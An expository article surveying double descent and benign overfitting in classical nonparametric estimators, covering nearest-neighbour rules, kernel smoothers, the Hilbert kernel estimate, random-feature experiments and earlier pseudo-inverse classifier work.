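# Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Classical Nonparametric Estimators

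## Nonparametric estimators, their risk and what it means to interpolate

Double descent is a pattern in a predictive model's test error, its error on data outside the training set. As the model grows more complex, test error falls, rises to a peak near the point where the model first fits its training data exactly, and then falls again. Benign overfitting is a related finding that some models fit noisy training data exactly and still predict new cases almost as well as any model could. Both became well known through neural networks, although Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) also plotted the double descent curve for decision trees and simpler regression models in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. By then, statisticians had spent decades fitting flexible curves to noisy data with nearest-neighbour averages, kernel smoothers, splines and trees.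 To tell whether either phenomenon occurs in those methods, we need to know how statisticians measure their error and when each method passes through every data point.

### The estimators

The data are n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). Each input x is a point with d coordinates and each response y is a number. The usual model is

yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ,

where the regression function f(x) is the average response at input x, and the noise εᵢ has mean zero and variance σ². Most of the theory also takes the noise to be independent of the input. Tibshirani and Wasserman (2017), in *Nonparametric Regression (and Classification)*, tell their students to be sceptical of that assumption and then adopt it for simplicity, as most authors do.

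A nonparametric estimator produces an estimate f̂ of f without assuming that f has a formula with a fixed, finite number of parameters. The estimator may still have coefficients. For example, someone who fits a sum of spline functions assumes only that some such sum is close to f.

The simplest example is k-nearest-neighbours regression, which predicts at x the plain average of the responses at the k training inputs closest to x. The Nadaraya-Watson smoother averages the responses with weights that typically fade with distance; a kernel function K sets the shape of the fading and a bandwidth h sets its scale. Both have the form

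f̂(x) = w₁(x)y₁ + … + wₙ(x)yₙ.

For nearest neighbours, wᵢ(x) is 1/k if xᵢ is among the k closest inputs and 0 otherwise. For Nadaraya-Watson,

wᵢ(x) = K(‖x − xᵢ‖/h) / Σⱼ K(‖x − xⱼ‖/h).

The weights do not depend on the responses in either case, which makes both estimators linear smoothers. They are linear in the responses, so doubling every y doubles every prediction, but f̂ can still be a nonlinear function of x.

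Series and spline regression work globally. The analyst picks p basis functions and finds their coefficients by least squares. The functions may be powers of x, sines and cosines, or, for splines, polynomial pieces that join smoothly at points called knots. A smoothing spline avoids the choice of knots by placing one at every input, and it penalises the curvature of the fit with strength λ. Kernel ridge regression extends this idea to many dimensions. It minimises squared training error plus λ times the squared norm of the fitted function, in a space of functions generated by a similarity measure K(x, z). ("Kernel" has a different meaning here than in Nadaraya-Watson.) The solution is f̂(x) = Σᵢ αᵢK(x, xᵢ) with α = (G + λI)⁻¹y, where G is the n × n matrix of similarities between training inputs. All of these methods are also linear smoothers.

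Decision trees are not linear smoothers, because their weights depend on the training responses. A tree-growing algorithm uses the responses to decide where to cut the input space into boxes, called leaves, and predicts the average training response within each one. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, still treat trees as smoothers, with learned weights instead of fixed ones.

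An estimator interpolates when f̂(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every training pair, so that training error is zero. Nearest neighbours interpolates at k = 1, as long as no two inputs coincide. Least squares on p basis functions interpolates once p reaches n, provided the n × p matrix of basis functions evaluated at the inputs has rank n. When p > n, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit exactly, and the analyst usually picks the one with the smallest norm. Kernel ridge regression interpolates at λ = 0 if G is invertible. A tree with n leaves can always interpolate, and Belkin and colleagues point out that fewer leaves are often enough. A kernel smoother with a box-shaped kernel and a tiny bandwidth returns yᵢ at xᵢ, but nearly everywhere else it has no training points to average. To interpolate and still give sensible predictions between the training points, a kernel smoother needs a singular kernel, one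 that goes to infinity at distance zero.

### Bias and variance

Fix a test input x and hold the training inputs fixed. A new response there is y₀ = f(x) + ε₀, and the expected squared error of the prediction splits into two parts:

E(y₀ − f̂(x))² = σ² + E(f̂(x) − f(x))².

The cross term vanishes because ε₀ has mean zero and is independent of the training data. No predictor can remove σ², so the remaining term is the excess risk. Averaged over test inputs, it is the squared distance between the estimate and the regression function, as Rakhlin (2018) presents it in *Lecture 18 Local Methods*.

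Now write f̄(x) for the average of f̂(x) over all possible draws of the training noise. Adding and subtracting f̄(x) inside the square gives

E(f̂(x) − f(x))² = (f̄(x) − f(x))² + E(f̂(x) − f̄(x))²,

and again the cross term is zero, this time because f̂(x) − f̄(x) averages to zero by construction. On the right stand the squared bias and the variance. For a linear smoother both are explicit. The average prediction is f̄(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x)f(xᵢ), so the bias is whatever distortion the weights would cause even on noiseless data. The variance is σ² Σᵢ wᵢ(x)².

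For k nearest neighbours there are k weights of 1/k, whose squares add up to 1/k, so the variance is σ²/k. The bias is the average of f(xᵢ) − f(x) over the k neighbours. Suppose f is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then the bias is at most L times the neighbours' average distance from x. If the n inputs spread evenly over a unit cube, a ball that holds k of them has volume of about k/n, and its radius is therefore proportional to (k/n)^(1/d). Tibshirani and Wasserman arrive in this way at the bound

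excess risk ≤ σ²/k + (CL)²(k/n)^(2/d),

where C is a constant that depends on the geometry. A larger neighbourhood averages away more noise but reaches further from x. The two terms balance when k is proportional to n^(2/(2+d)), which gives an excess risk of order n^(−2/(2+d)), and no estimator can achieve a faster rate over all Lipschitz functions. The exponent is unkind to high dimensions. Leaving constants aside, an excess risk of 0.1 takes about 100 observations when d = 2 and about a million when d = 10.

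The Nadaraya-Watson smoother behaves in nearly the same way, with h acting as the radius. Its squared bias is of order h². A ball of radius h holds roughly nh^d points, so the smoother's variance is of order 1/(nh^d).

For example, if d = 2, n = 100, σ² = 1 and CL = 2, and we treat the bound as exact, the excess risk is 1/k + 0.04k. The test error is higher by σ² = 1.

| k | Variance | Squared bias | Excess risk | Test error |
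|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2.04 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 2.04 |

The fit becomes more flexible from the bottom row to the top, and test error falls and then rises in the familiar U shape. The top row is the interpolating rule, and nearly all of its excess risk comes from the noise it copies from a single neighbour. With more data, the bias of 0.04 would shrink towards zero, but the variance would stay at σ².

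### The effective number of parameters

A larger k means a less complex estimator, h and λ have their own scales, and none of the three can be compared directly with a count of coefficients. Statisticians put them on a common scale using the effective number of parameters, also called the degrees of freedom. The weights at the training inputs form an n × n matrix S, whose entry in row i and column j is the weight of yⱼ in the prediction at xᵢ. The effective number of parameters is the sum of the diagonal entries of S, which is the total weight that training points give to their own responses.

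For k nearest neighbours, every training point is its own closest neighbour and gets weight 1/k in its own fitted value, so the sum is n/k. The five rows of the table correspond to 100, 50, 20, 10 and 4 effective parameters. A course page, *Introduction to Local Methods for Regression and Classification*, motivates n/k with an approximation in which the input space is cut into n/k separate regions of k observations each, and one mean is estimated per region. The match is not exact because neighbourhoods move with x and overlap. For least squares on p basis functions, with p no larger than n, the formula gives p. For a cubic smoothing spline, it falls from n at λ = 0 towards 2, the count for a straight line, as λ grows.

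For a linear smoother, the error on fresh responses at the training inputs exceeds the training error on average by 2σ²/n times the effective number of parameters. Adding this amount to the training error therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the error on fresh responses, and one can choose k or λ by minimising this estimate.

If a linear smoother reproduces every yᵢ whatever the responses are, each training point has weight one in its own fitted value and the count is n. The count is therefore the same for all such interpolating smoothers, however differently they behave between the data points, which is why Curth and colleagues extended the measure to inputs outside the training set.

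### Fixed and random design

In a fixed design, we evaluate the estimator at the inputs it was trained on, with new noise in the responses. In a random design, we draw new inputs as well. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, distinguish an intermediate case, in which the training inputs are random but the test inputs still equal them, and find that for estimating prediction error it is basically the same as the fixed case. Moving to new inputs changes the answer. They write the difference between random-design and fixed-design error as an excess bias plus an excess variance and prove that neither can be negative for least squares. Under heavy ridge regularisation, however, the excess variance is negative.

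In a fixed design, an interpolating rule predicts yᵢ at xᵢ. The new response at xᵢ has the same mean as yᵢ and independent noise, so the expected squared difference between them is 2σ². Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, points out that every interpolating model therefore has the same fixed-design error, so the error curve is flat past the interpolation threshold and a second descent is impossible. Interpolation also cannot be harmless in this setting unless there is no noise. Curth offers the reliance of much textbook intuition on fixed designs as one reason why statisticians did not see double descent earlier. This explanation is less convincing for the estimators discussed here because, as Rosset and Tibshirani remark, nonparametric regression theory commonly treats the inputs as random.

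A random design also changes the textbook account of bias. At a training input, the one-nearest-neighbour rule has no bias because the neighbour is the point itself. At a new input x₀, the nearest neighbour is some distance away, and the rule's bias is the full difference in f between the two points. Several neighbours on different sides of x₀ may have an average position closer to x₀ than any one of them. Curth splits the bias into a matching part, due to the gap between x₀ and the average position of its neighbours, and an averaging part, due to the curvature of f. Moving from one neighbour to a few tends to reduce the matching part and increase the averaging part.

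Curth tested this on simulated data with 100 training points, five uniform inputs and a nonlinear f. With a noise standard deviation of 5, squared bias at new inputs was itself U-shaped in k. Bias and variance both fell as k grew from 1 to 10, so there was no trade-off between them in that range. Without noise, test error at new inputs was still U-shaped in k. This cannot be derived from the bound behind the table above, because the bound's bias term always increases with k. This is one simulation on one function, but the mechanism is simple enough that the effect should appear wherever neighbours are sparse.

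### Three questions about interpolation

Belkin and colleagues quote a corollary of the U-shaped curve from *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, the standard textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman: a model with zero training error "is overfit to the training data and will ...". The top row of the table fits that description well.

Under a random design, zero training error does not by itself determine the risk at new inputs. Overwriting any good predictor's values at the n training inputs with the observed responses makes its training error zero. If the inputs have a continuous distribution, a new input matches a training input with probability zero, so the test error is unchanged. *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?* (Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov, 2019) mentions this construction and allows that one may find it unnatural, but focuses on classical smoothers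 that interpolate and predict well without such a modification. Rakhlin blames the confusion on the word "overfitting", which people use both for a very close fit and for low bias with high variance. Curth also objects to the word because its dictionary meaning already includes harm, which makes "benign overfitting" a contradiction. She prefers "benign interpolation", though the older phrase is still in use.

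Authors who write about double descent often merge three questions that have separate answers.

Test error can peak at an interpolation threshold and then fall again only if model complexity can keep increasing after training error reaches zero. Least squares on a growing basis meets this condition because the number of basis functions p can exceed the sample size n. In nearest neighbours, complexity is greatest at k = 1, exactly where interpolation begins, so varying k cannot produce a second descent, however well or badly the one-neighbour rule predicts. A single decision tree also reaches its limit once its leaves are pure. Going further requires changing the model, for instance by averaging many trees.

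*Can an interpolating rule still predict well?* This question is about the risk of one rule, either at a given n or in the limit of large n, so it involves no axis. The overwritten predictor shows that the answer can be yes without any curve. Double descent can also occur without giving a reason to interpolate, since a curve may peak at the threshold and fall again but stay above the error of the best model that does not interpolate.

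A risk curve can be non-monotone for reasons other than double descent. In Curth's noiseless experiment, error goes down and up because of bias alone. *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir, 2025) studies smoothers with weights 1/distance^a and proves that the quality of their predictions changes non-monotonically with a. These smoothers fit the training data exactly for any a > 0, so there is no interpolation threshold along that axis. A bump in test error is therefore not evidence of double descent until someone has checked where training error reaches zero.

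### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

The usual way to classify how well interpolating rules predict comes from Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*. They keep d fixed and classify a rule by the limit of its expected risk as n grows. Overfitting is benign if the limit is the lowest risk any predictor could reach, meaning that the rule is consistent. It is catastrophic in regression if the limit is infinite, and in classification if the limit is the error rate of random guessing. Everything in between is tempered. In practice, they classify a rule by plotting its limiting error against the amount of noise in the training responses, which they call a noise profile.

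One-nearest-neighbour regression is tempered by this standard. Its bias vanishes as the data fill the space, but its variance does not, so its excess risk tends to σ². With any fixed number k of neighbours, the excess risk tends to σ²/k. It vanishes only if k grows with n, but more slowly than n, and the rule then no longer interpolates. Mallinar and colleagues put regression with exactly as many parameters as data points in the catastrophic class, so the estimator at the threshold peak can also be a catastrophic interpolator.

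Barzilai and colleagues define catastrophic overfitting differently. They consider binary classification in which each training label is flipped with probability q, and they measure error against the true, unflipped labels. Overfitting is benign if this error tends to zero, and tempered if its limit is bounded by a function of q that goes to zero as q does. It is catastrophic if, for some admissible input distribution and some target, the error stays above a positive constant that does not depend on q.

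Barzilai and colleagues changed the definition because the older one can classify a nearly useless predictor as tempered, a reason they credit to earlier work by Medvedev and colleagues. For example, in a population where 70% of cases belong to class A, a rule could memorise the training points and answer "class A" everywhere else. The rule would be wrong 30% of the time, which is better than chance, so it counts as tempered under the older definition, even though its error would still be 30% if the labels contained no noise. Under Barzilai and colleagues' criterion, it is catastrophic. However, Mallinar and colleagues assume balanced classes, where such a rule would be wrong half the time, and say that the definitions need adjusting otherwise.

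The two criteria differ even more in regression. If an interpolator's excess risk levels off at a large finite value and stays there as σ² goes to zero, the interpolator is tempered under a criterion that reserves "catastrophic" for infinite risk. A criterion based on vanishing noise would make it catastrophic if carried over to regression. Mallinar and colleagues also classify a method on a given data distribution, whereas Barzilai and colleagues call it catastrophic if it does badly on even one target function.

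## Interpolating rules in statistics before 2018: nearest neighbour and inverse-distance weighting

In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart published a bound on the error of the one-nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training input. In the limit of a large sample, the classifier errs at most twice as often as the best possible one. Because it fits every training label, the bound is a guarantee for an interpolating rule on noisy labels. In *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification*, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2014) trace the theory of nearest-neighbour rules back to work by Fix and Hodges in the early 1950s.

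### Cover and Hart's bound

Let the labels be 0 or 1, and let η(x) be the probability that an input at x has label 1. The best possible classifier picks the more likely label and errs at x with probability r(x) = min(η(x), 1 − η(x)). The average of r(x) over the input distribution is the Bayes error R*.

The one-nearest-neighbour rule errs when the test label differs from the neighbour's label. Once we know the two inputs, x and its neighbour x′, the labels are independent, so they differ with probability

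η(x)(1 − η(x′)) + (1 − η(x))η(x′).

As n grows, x′ closes in on x. If η is continuous at x, the expression tends to 2η(x)(1 − η(x)), which equals 2r(x)(1 − r(x)) because r(x) is one of the two factors. Its average over inputs is 2R* − 2E[r(x)²]. The mean of a square is never smaller than the square of the mean, and therefore

limiting error ≤ 2R* − 2R*² = 2R*(1 − R*) ≤ 2R*.

Cover and Hart needed a continuity condition like the one used here, but Stone later proved the inequality for every joint distribution of inputs and labels.

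Suppose every input has one true label and chance flips each observed label independently with probability q = 0.1. The best possible classifier always gives the true label, so it disagrees with 10% of the noisy test labels. The one-nearest-neighbour rule errs when exactly one of the test label and the neighbour's label has flipped, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Its error against the true labels is 0.10, the probability that the neighbour's label has flipped.

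The gap between the limiting error of the one-nearest-neighbour rule and the error R* of the best classifier is at most R*(1 − 2R*), which peaks at 0.125 when R* = 0.25. The actual gap depends on how the noise is distributed across the inputs. If every label is flipped with probability 0.25, the rule's limiting error is 0.375. If half of the inputs have certain labels and the other half have labels decided by a fair coin, R* is again 0.25, but the rule also reaches 0.25, because any guess about a fair-coin label is wrong half the time.

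In regression the factor is exactly two, because the best possible error is σ² and the rule's excess risk also tends to σ², for a total of 2σ². In classification the rule's error also tends to twice the label variance, or 2η(1 − η), because two 0-or-1 labels have a squared difference of one when they disagree. But when the label is uncertain, the best classifier's error, min(η, 1 − η), is larger than the variance, so the factor is less than two. In the example the variance is 0.09, the rule's error tends to 0.18, and the best classifier's error is 0.10.

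Barzilai and colleagues cite this rule as the classic case of tempered overfitting, since its excess error shrinks in proportion to the flip rate.

### Consistency requires giving up the exact fit

With a fixed number k of neighbours, some of the noise remains however large the sample is. The table continues the example with q = 0.1 and gives the limiting error of a majority vote among k neighbours as n grows. On the training set, each point counts as one of its own k neighbours.

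| k | Training error | Test error on noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.180 |
| 3 | 0.090 | 0.122 |
| 5 | 0.098 | 0.107 |
| 9 | 0.100 | 0.101 |

Test error falls towards 0.10 while training error rises towards 0.10. A tenth of the training labels are wrong, so a classifier that predicts the true labels has a training error equal to the noise level.

To remove the remaining excess error, k must grow with n, but more slowly than n. If k were always a tenth of the sample, the rule would average over the nearest tenth of the population at every sample size, and the neighbours would not get closer to x as n grew. Stone proved in 1977 that a large class of estimators, including nearest-neighbour averages, is consistent under conditions of this kind. As Devroye and Wagner (1980) describe the result in *On the L1 Convergence of Kernel Estimators of Regression Functions*, the average absolute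 distance between the estimate and the regression function tends to zero for every joint distribution in which the response has a finite mean absolute value. The theorem does not require f to be smooth or the inputs to have a density. For k nearest neighbours, Devroye, Gyorfi and colleagues (1994), in *On the strong universal consistency of nearest neighbor regression function estimates*, give the conditions as k → ∞ and k/n → 0, with suitable handling of ties in distance, and call them "the best possible".

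If k = √n, for example, 10,000 observations give k = 100. The variance is 0.01σ², the neighbourhood holds 1% of the data, and a training point has a weight of only 1/100 in its own fitted value, so the fit is far from exact.

### Shepard's inverse-distance weighting

A plain average over k neighbours gives a training point the same weight in its own fitted value as in the prediction at a new input nearby. To interpolate, a rule must give the point a weight of one in its own fitted value, while consistency requires the point's weight at new inputs to tend to zero as the sample grows. Weights that rise steeply as the distance to the training point shrinks can meet both requirements.

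Donald Shepard introduced such weights in 1968, at a conference of the Association for Computing Machinery, for the purpose of drawing a smooth surface through irregularly spaced points in the plane. The estimate at x is

f̂(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ/‖x − xᵢ‖^a / Σⱼ 1/‖x − xⱼ‖^a,

with f̂(xᵢ) = yᵢ at the data points. Barnhill, Dube and Little (1983) state the formula for any positive exponent, and Chhor, Sigalla and Tsybakov (2022), in *Benign overfitting and adaptive nonparametric regression*, identify Shepard's method with a = 2 in the plane. To see why it interpolates, take three data points at distances 0.1, 1 and 2 from x. With a = 2 their raw weights are 100, 1 and 0.25, so the nearest point already has 98.8% of the total, and its share tends to one as x approaches it.

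Shepard's method is a Nadaraya-Watson smoother with a singular kernel, but his successors studied the smoothness of the surfaces it produced rather than its behaviour as a statistical estimator. Their data were mostly clean, so it was natural to require the surface to pass through every point. According to Belkin and colleagues, nobody gave a statistical guarantee for interpolants of this type until 1998.

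### The Hilbert kernel estimate

That guarantee came from Devroye, Györfi and Krzyżak (1998), in *The Hilbert Kernel Regression Estimate*. They used the weights 1/‖x − xᵢ‖^d, where d is the input dimension. According to Chhor and colleagues, the three did not know of Shepard's work. The estimate is named after the Hilbert integral, which has a similar kernel.

The estimate has no bandwidth. Inserting a bandwidth h would turn each weight into h^d/‖x − xᵢ‖^d, and the factor h^d would cancel between numerator and denominator. This property attracted the statisticians, and the paper's abstract emphasises the missing smoothing parameter without mentioning the exact fit. The estimate therefore has no complexity parameter that could be varied to produce a peak in test error, so it is relevant to harmless interpolation but not to double descent.

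Devroye and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to f in probability if the inputs have a density and the responses are bounded.

1. Sort the data by distance from x, and let ρ(x) be the density of inputs there. A ball of small radius r holds about nρ(x)V_d r^d points, where V_d is the volume of the unit ball. The i-th nearest point therefore lies where nρ(x)V_d r^d is about i, and its raw weight 1/r^d is proportional to 1/i.

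2. The raw weights add up to something proportional to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is about ln n and grows without limit. The i-th neighbour's share is then about 1/(i ln n), which tends to zero for every fixed i. No single response keeps a fixed influence, and the noise averages out.

3. The weight nevertheless stays local. The farther half of the data contributes only about ln 2 to a sum of about ln n. With a million observations, the nearest thousand hold about 52% of the weight and the farther half of the sample holds about 5%.

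With a larger exponent, the sum in step 2 would converge and a few neighbours would keep their influence, while with a smaller one, distant points would dominate.

Devroye and Krzyżak (2002), in *New Multivariate Product Density Estimators*, report that the sum of 1/‖x − xᵢ‖^d, divided by V_d n ln n, converges in probability to the density ρ(x) at almost every x. The denominator of the inverse-distance weighting estimate is therefore a density estimate, up to a known factor.

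### Convergence in probability, and why it is not stronger

The three steps treat the nearest points as if they sat at their typical distances. Sometimes a data point lands much closer to x. If its distance is r, its raw weight is 1/r^d and all the others together contribute about V_d ρ(x) n ln n, so its share is

w ≈ 1/(1 + Z), with Z = V_d ρ(x) r^d n ln n.

Mitra and Sire, in *Parameter-free Statistically Consistent Interpolation* (2021), prove that this is the limit of the point's average weight. The point has half of the total weight when Z = 1, and a random observation falls that close with probability of about 1/(n ln n). The chance that at least one of n observations does is about 1/ln n, or 14% at n = 1,000 and 7% at n = 1,000,000. The estimate therefore has a spike at every data point, but the spikes together cover a shrinking share of the input space as n grows. At a fixed x, the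 estimate converges in probability to f(x).

As observations keep arriving, the estimate at x does not settle permanently at f(x), so it does not converge almost surely. The n-th observation lands close enough to x to take half the weight with probability of about 1/(n ln n). These probabilities sum to infinity over all n and the observations are independent, so such arrivals never stop. Each one pulls the estimate about halfway to a single noisy response until later data dilute it. They are extremely rare, however. The expected number between the thousandth and the millionth observation is ln ln 10⁶ − ln ln 10³ = ln 2, or about 0.7, and it is the same between the millionth and the trillionth. Mitra and Sire give a heuristic argument of this kind, and Devroye and colleagues had already proved with a specific example that almost sure convergence can fail.

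### The rate of Mitra and Sire

The 1998 theorem gave no rate. The formula for w supplies one with little effort. On average, dz/ln n data points have a Z between z and z + dz, so the expected sum of squared weights is

(1/ln n) ∫₀^∞ dz/(1 + z)² = 1/ln n.

The variance of a linear smoother is σ² times this sum, which gives σ²/ln n. Mitra and Sire prove that the excess risk at x is asymptotically equal to σ²(x)/ln n, where σ²(x) is the noise variance at x. They assume that the density is positive at x, that the density, f and the noise variance are continuous there, and that f and the noise variance do not grow too fast far away. The squared bias is usually of order 1/(ln n)² and becomes negligible relative to the variance as n grows. *AI without networks*, their 2023 revision of the paper, repeats the result and notes that it has no unknown constants and does not depend on dimension.

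At n = 1,000, where ln n is 6.9, the excess risk is about 0.145σ² and the total test error is about 1.145σ². At n = 1,000,000, the excess is about 0.072σ², so a thousand times more data halves it. Reducing it to 0.01σ² would take e¹⁰⁰ observations, or roughly 10⁴³. These figures are rough because the corrections to the formula also shrink only logarithmically. When Mitra and Sire simulated the weights for 65,536 points, they replaced ln n with ln(n ln n), which increased the value from 11.1 to 13.5.

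The Hilbert estimate is about as noisy as an average of 7 responses at the smaller sample size and 14 at the larger. A k-nearest-neighbour rule in two dimensions could average on the order of a thousand responses out of a million. The Hilbert estimate also does not improve when f is smooth, whereas singular kernels with a bandwidth and a weaker singularity attain the optimal rate.

The result can still be useful for flipped labels. When q = 0.1, labels at an input of class 1 have mean 0.9 and variance 0.09, so a classifier that thresholds the estimate at 0.5 is wrong only if the estimate is off by at least 0.4. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of this is at most about 0.09/(0.16 ln n), which is 8% at n = 1,000 and 4% at n = 1,000,000. The one-nearest-neighbour rule has a 10% error rate against the true labels for any n, and both rules fit every flipped label.

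Mitra and Sire expect the estimate to compare better with conventional methods as the dimension grows, because its convergence rate does not deteriorate as theirs do. The argument is less persuasive at realistic sample sizes. If a million points are spread evenly over a 20-dimensional unit cube, the one nearest to the centre is typically about 0.6 away, more than half the side of the cube. The bias then depends on how much f changes over that distance. The leading term σ²/ln n leaves out this bias, so it may describe the error poorly until n is large enough to put points near x.

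The theorem also concerns one input at a time. Mitra and Sire show that the estimate generally converges to a wrong value where the density of inputs is zero, as it can be at the edge of the data. Chhor and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was unclear whether the Hilbert estimate achieves any rate of convergence, although Mitra and Sire had posted their pointwise result the year before.

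## Double descent as described for neural networks, and its precursors

The one-nearest-neighbour rule and the Hilbert estimate fit every data point, but neither has a setting that can be increased further once the fit is exact. In 2019, Belkin and colleagues studied models that have one, plotting test error against the number of parameters well past the number needed for zero training error. They called the resulting shape double descent. Their two main examples were random-feature regression and a small neural network, and they reported similar curves for forests and boosted trees.

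### Random Fourier features

A random Fourier feature is a wave exp(√−1⟨v, x⟩) in the input x, where the vector v is drawn from a normal distribution and sets the wave's direction and frequency. The model is a weighted sum of p such waves. Since the waves stay fixed and least squares chooses only the weights, this is series regression on a random basis, and therefore a linear smoother. It is also a two-layer neural network with an untrained first layer. For p > n, Belkin and colleagues used the minimum-norm solution.

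They trained the model on 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. As p grew towards 10,000, test error followed the usual U-shaped curve. It peaked at p = n = 10,000, where the model could not classify digits at all. It then fell again and ended below the lowest point of the U. The same pattern appeared with photographs, speech recordings and newsgroup texts. Each curve came from a single run, because repeated runs barely differed.

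The best predictor was the limit of infinitely many features, where the model becomes kernel ridge regression with a Gaussian kernel and λ = 0, which interpolates. The right-hand end of the curve is therefore a nonparametric estimator, and the models with finite p approximate it. On this reading, the second descent occurs because the approximation to a good estimator improves as p grows. The experiment is weak evidence about whether fitting noise is harmless, however, because MNIST has very few wrong labels.

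### The two-layer network

Belkin and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of H units and 10 outputs, one per digit, on 4,000 MNIST images of 784 pixels each. They trained both layers by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps on batches of data. Each hidden unit adds 785 incoming weights (one per pixel and a constant) and 10 outgoing ones, so the network has 795H + 10 parameters. To fit the data exactly, it must match 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 numbers. Test error peaked where the parameter count reached about 40,000, at roughly 50 hidden units, and fell again in wider networks.

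This curve is harder to interpret than the one for random features because gradient descent may not find the best fit that a network allows. A larger network can then have a higher training error than a smaller one, which hides the pattern. Belkin and colleagues therefore started each network below the threshold from the trained weights of the next smaller one, and each network above it from random weights.

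Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, reran the experiment and found that the second descent on MNIST begins exactly where the starting weights change. They suggest that the second descent may be an artefact of this switch. The switch may well have sharpened the published MNIST curve, but a peak can occur without it. Belkin and colleagues had also trained MNIST networks from random weights at every size, and double descent was still clearly visible, although the results varied much more between runs. Allerbo and Schön used random weights throughout on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and also saw a second descent in test error as they added hidden units.

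### The small-norm explanation

All models past the threshold have the same training error, so training error cannot explain why the larger ones predict better. Belkin and colleagues attribute the improvement to the norm of the fitted function, which they treat as a measure of its roughness. Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, puts the argument in terms of nested classes. Let H₁ be a class of functions contained in a larger class H₂, and let S₁ and S₂ be the functions in each that fit the data exactly. Every member of S₁ also belongs to S₂, and therefore

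min over S₂ of ‖f‖ ≤ min over S₁ of ‖f‖.

For example, suppose a single data point has y = 1 and one feature equal to 0.1. The only exact fit gives this feature a coefficient of 10. If we add a second feature equal to 1 at the same point, the minimum-norm fit has coefficients of about 0.10 and 0.99, and the norm drops from 10 to about 1. At a new input where the features equal 1 and 0.5, the one-feature model predicts 10 and the two-feature model predicts about 0.59. The second prediction is much smaller because the two-feature model fits the data point mostly through the second feature, so it doesn't need a large coefficient on the first.

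Belkin and colleagues illustrated the effect by fitting ten data points, each with a single input x, using random features of the form max(v₁x + v₂, 0). With 40 features the fitted curve swung wildly, and the norm of its coefficients, rescaled for the number of features, was about 695. With 4,000 features the curve looked smooth and the norm was about 159. In the MNIST experiment, the norm of the coefficients also peaked at p = n and then declined along with the test error.

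They also proved a theorem for noiseless data. Suppose yᵢ = f(xᵢ) exactly, with f in the function space of the kernel, and let f̂ be any function in that space that interpolates. With high probability the largest gap between f̂ and f on a cube is at most

A exp(−B(n/log n)^(1/d)) (‖f‖ + ‖f̂‖),

where A and B are constants. Since f itself fits noiseless data, the minimum-norm interpolant has a norm no larger than ‖f‖, and it has the smallest bound of all interpolants.

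The theorem applies poorly to the experiments, though. With noise, f no longer fits the data, and the norm of the interpolant can grow well beyond ‖f‖. The exponent 1/d also makes the bound nearly useless for images. With d = 784, doubling n from 10,000 to 20,000 changes (n/log n)^(1/d) by less than 0.1%.

The nested-class argument relies on an assumption, stated by Belkin, that the norm is the right measure of simplicity for the problem. If the true function has a large norm, a small-norm fit may be poor. Even when the assumption holds, the argument only supports comparisons between interpolating functions. It gives a reason for the error to fall from its peak, but not for it to fall close to the noise level, as benign overfitting requires.

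### Why statisticians had not seen the curve

Belkin and colleagues ended their paper by asking why the pattern "may have been historically overlooked". Classical work on linear models usually took a small, fixed set of features, so the number of features p did not exceed the sample size n. Nonparametric statistics used rich families, but almost always with smoothing or a penalty, which can prevent interpolation and flatten the peak. Random Fourier features could have shown the curve, but people adopted them to approximate kernel machines with less computation. They save computation only when p is much smaller than n, so few users had reason to approach the interpolation threshold.

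For neural networks, the obstacles to observing the peak were practical. The peak covers a narrow range of network sizes, so someone who tries only a few widths can miss it. Users also commonly stop training once the error on held-out data stops improving, often before the network fits the training data exactly. In large problems, the interpolation threshold could be out of reach. For ImageNet, an image collection with about a million examples and a thousand classes, the threshold would be roughly a billion parameters, more than many ImageNet networks had in 2019.

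Among nonparametric estimators, the argument fits series and spline regression best. Few analysts using these methods raised p past n, plausibly because they usually penalised or chose a small p.

### Pseudo-inverse classifiers, 1989 to 2000

The curve had appeared in print three decades earlier. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020), a letter to the journal that published the 2019 paper, lists examples from physics and pattern recognition. All of them concern a linear classifier fitted to the class labels by minimum-norm least squares. Physicists called this fit the pseudo-inverse solution, after the matrix operation that computes it.

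Vallet and co-workers showed the peak experimentally in 1989, on artificial data. They found that some regularisation helps. They plotted a learning curve, which varies the sample size n while the number of features p stays fixed, instead of a curve in p. The behaviour depends mainly on the ratio n/p, so both kinds of curve peak near n = p. In 1990, Opper and co-workers supplied the first theory. They proved, for particular settings and in the limit of many features, that the error of the pseudo-inverse solution falls as soon as n/p moves away from 1 in either direction.

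In the pattern-recognition literature, the same method is called the pseudo-Fisher linear discriminant. Raudys and Duin analysed its error peak in 1998, and in the same year Skurichina and Duin showed that adding random features to the data can improve a classifier at p = n. In 2000 Duin published feature curves on real data, which Loog and colleagues find quite similar to the random-feature curves of 2019.

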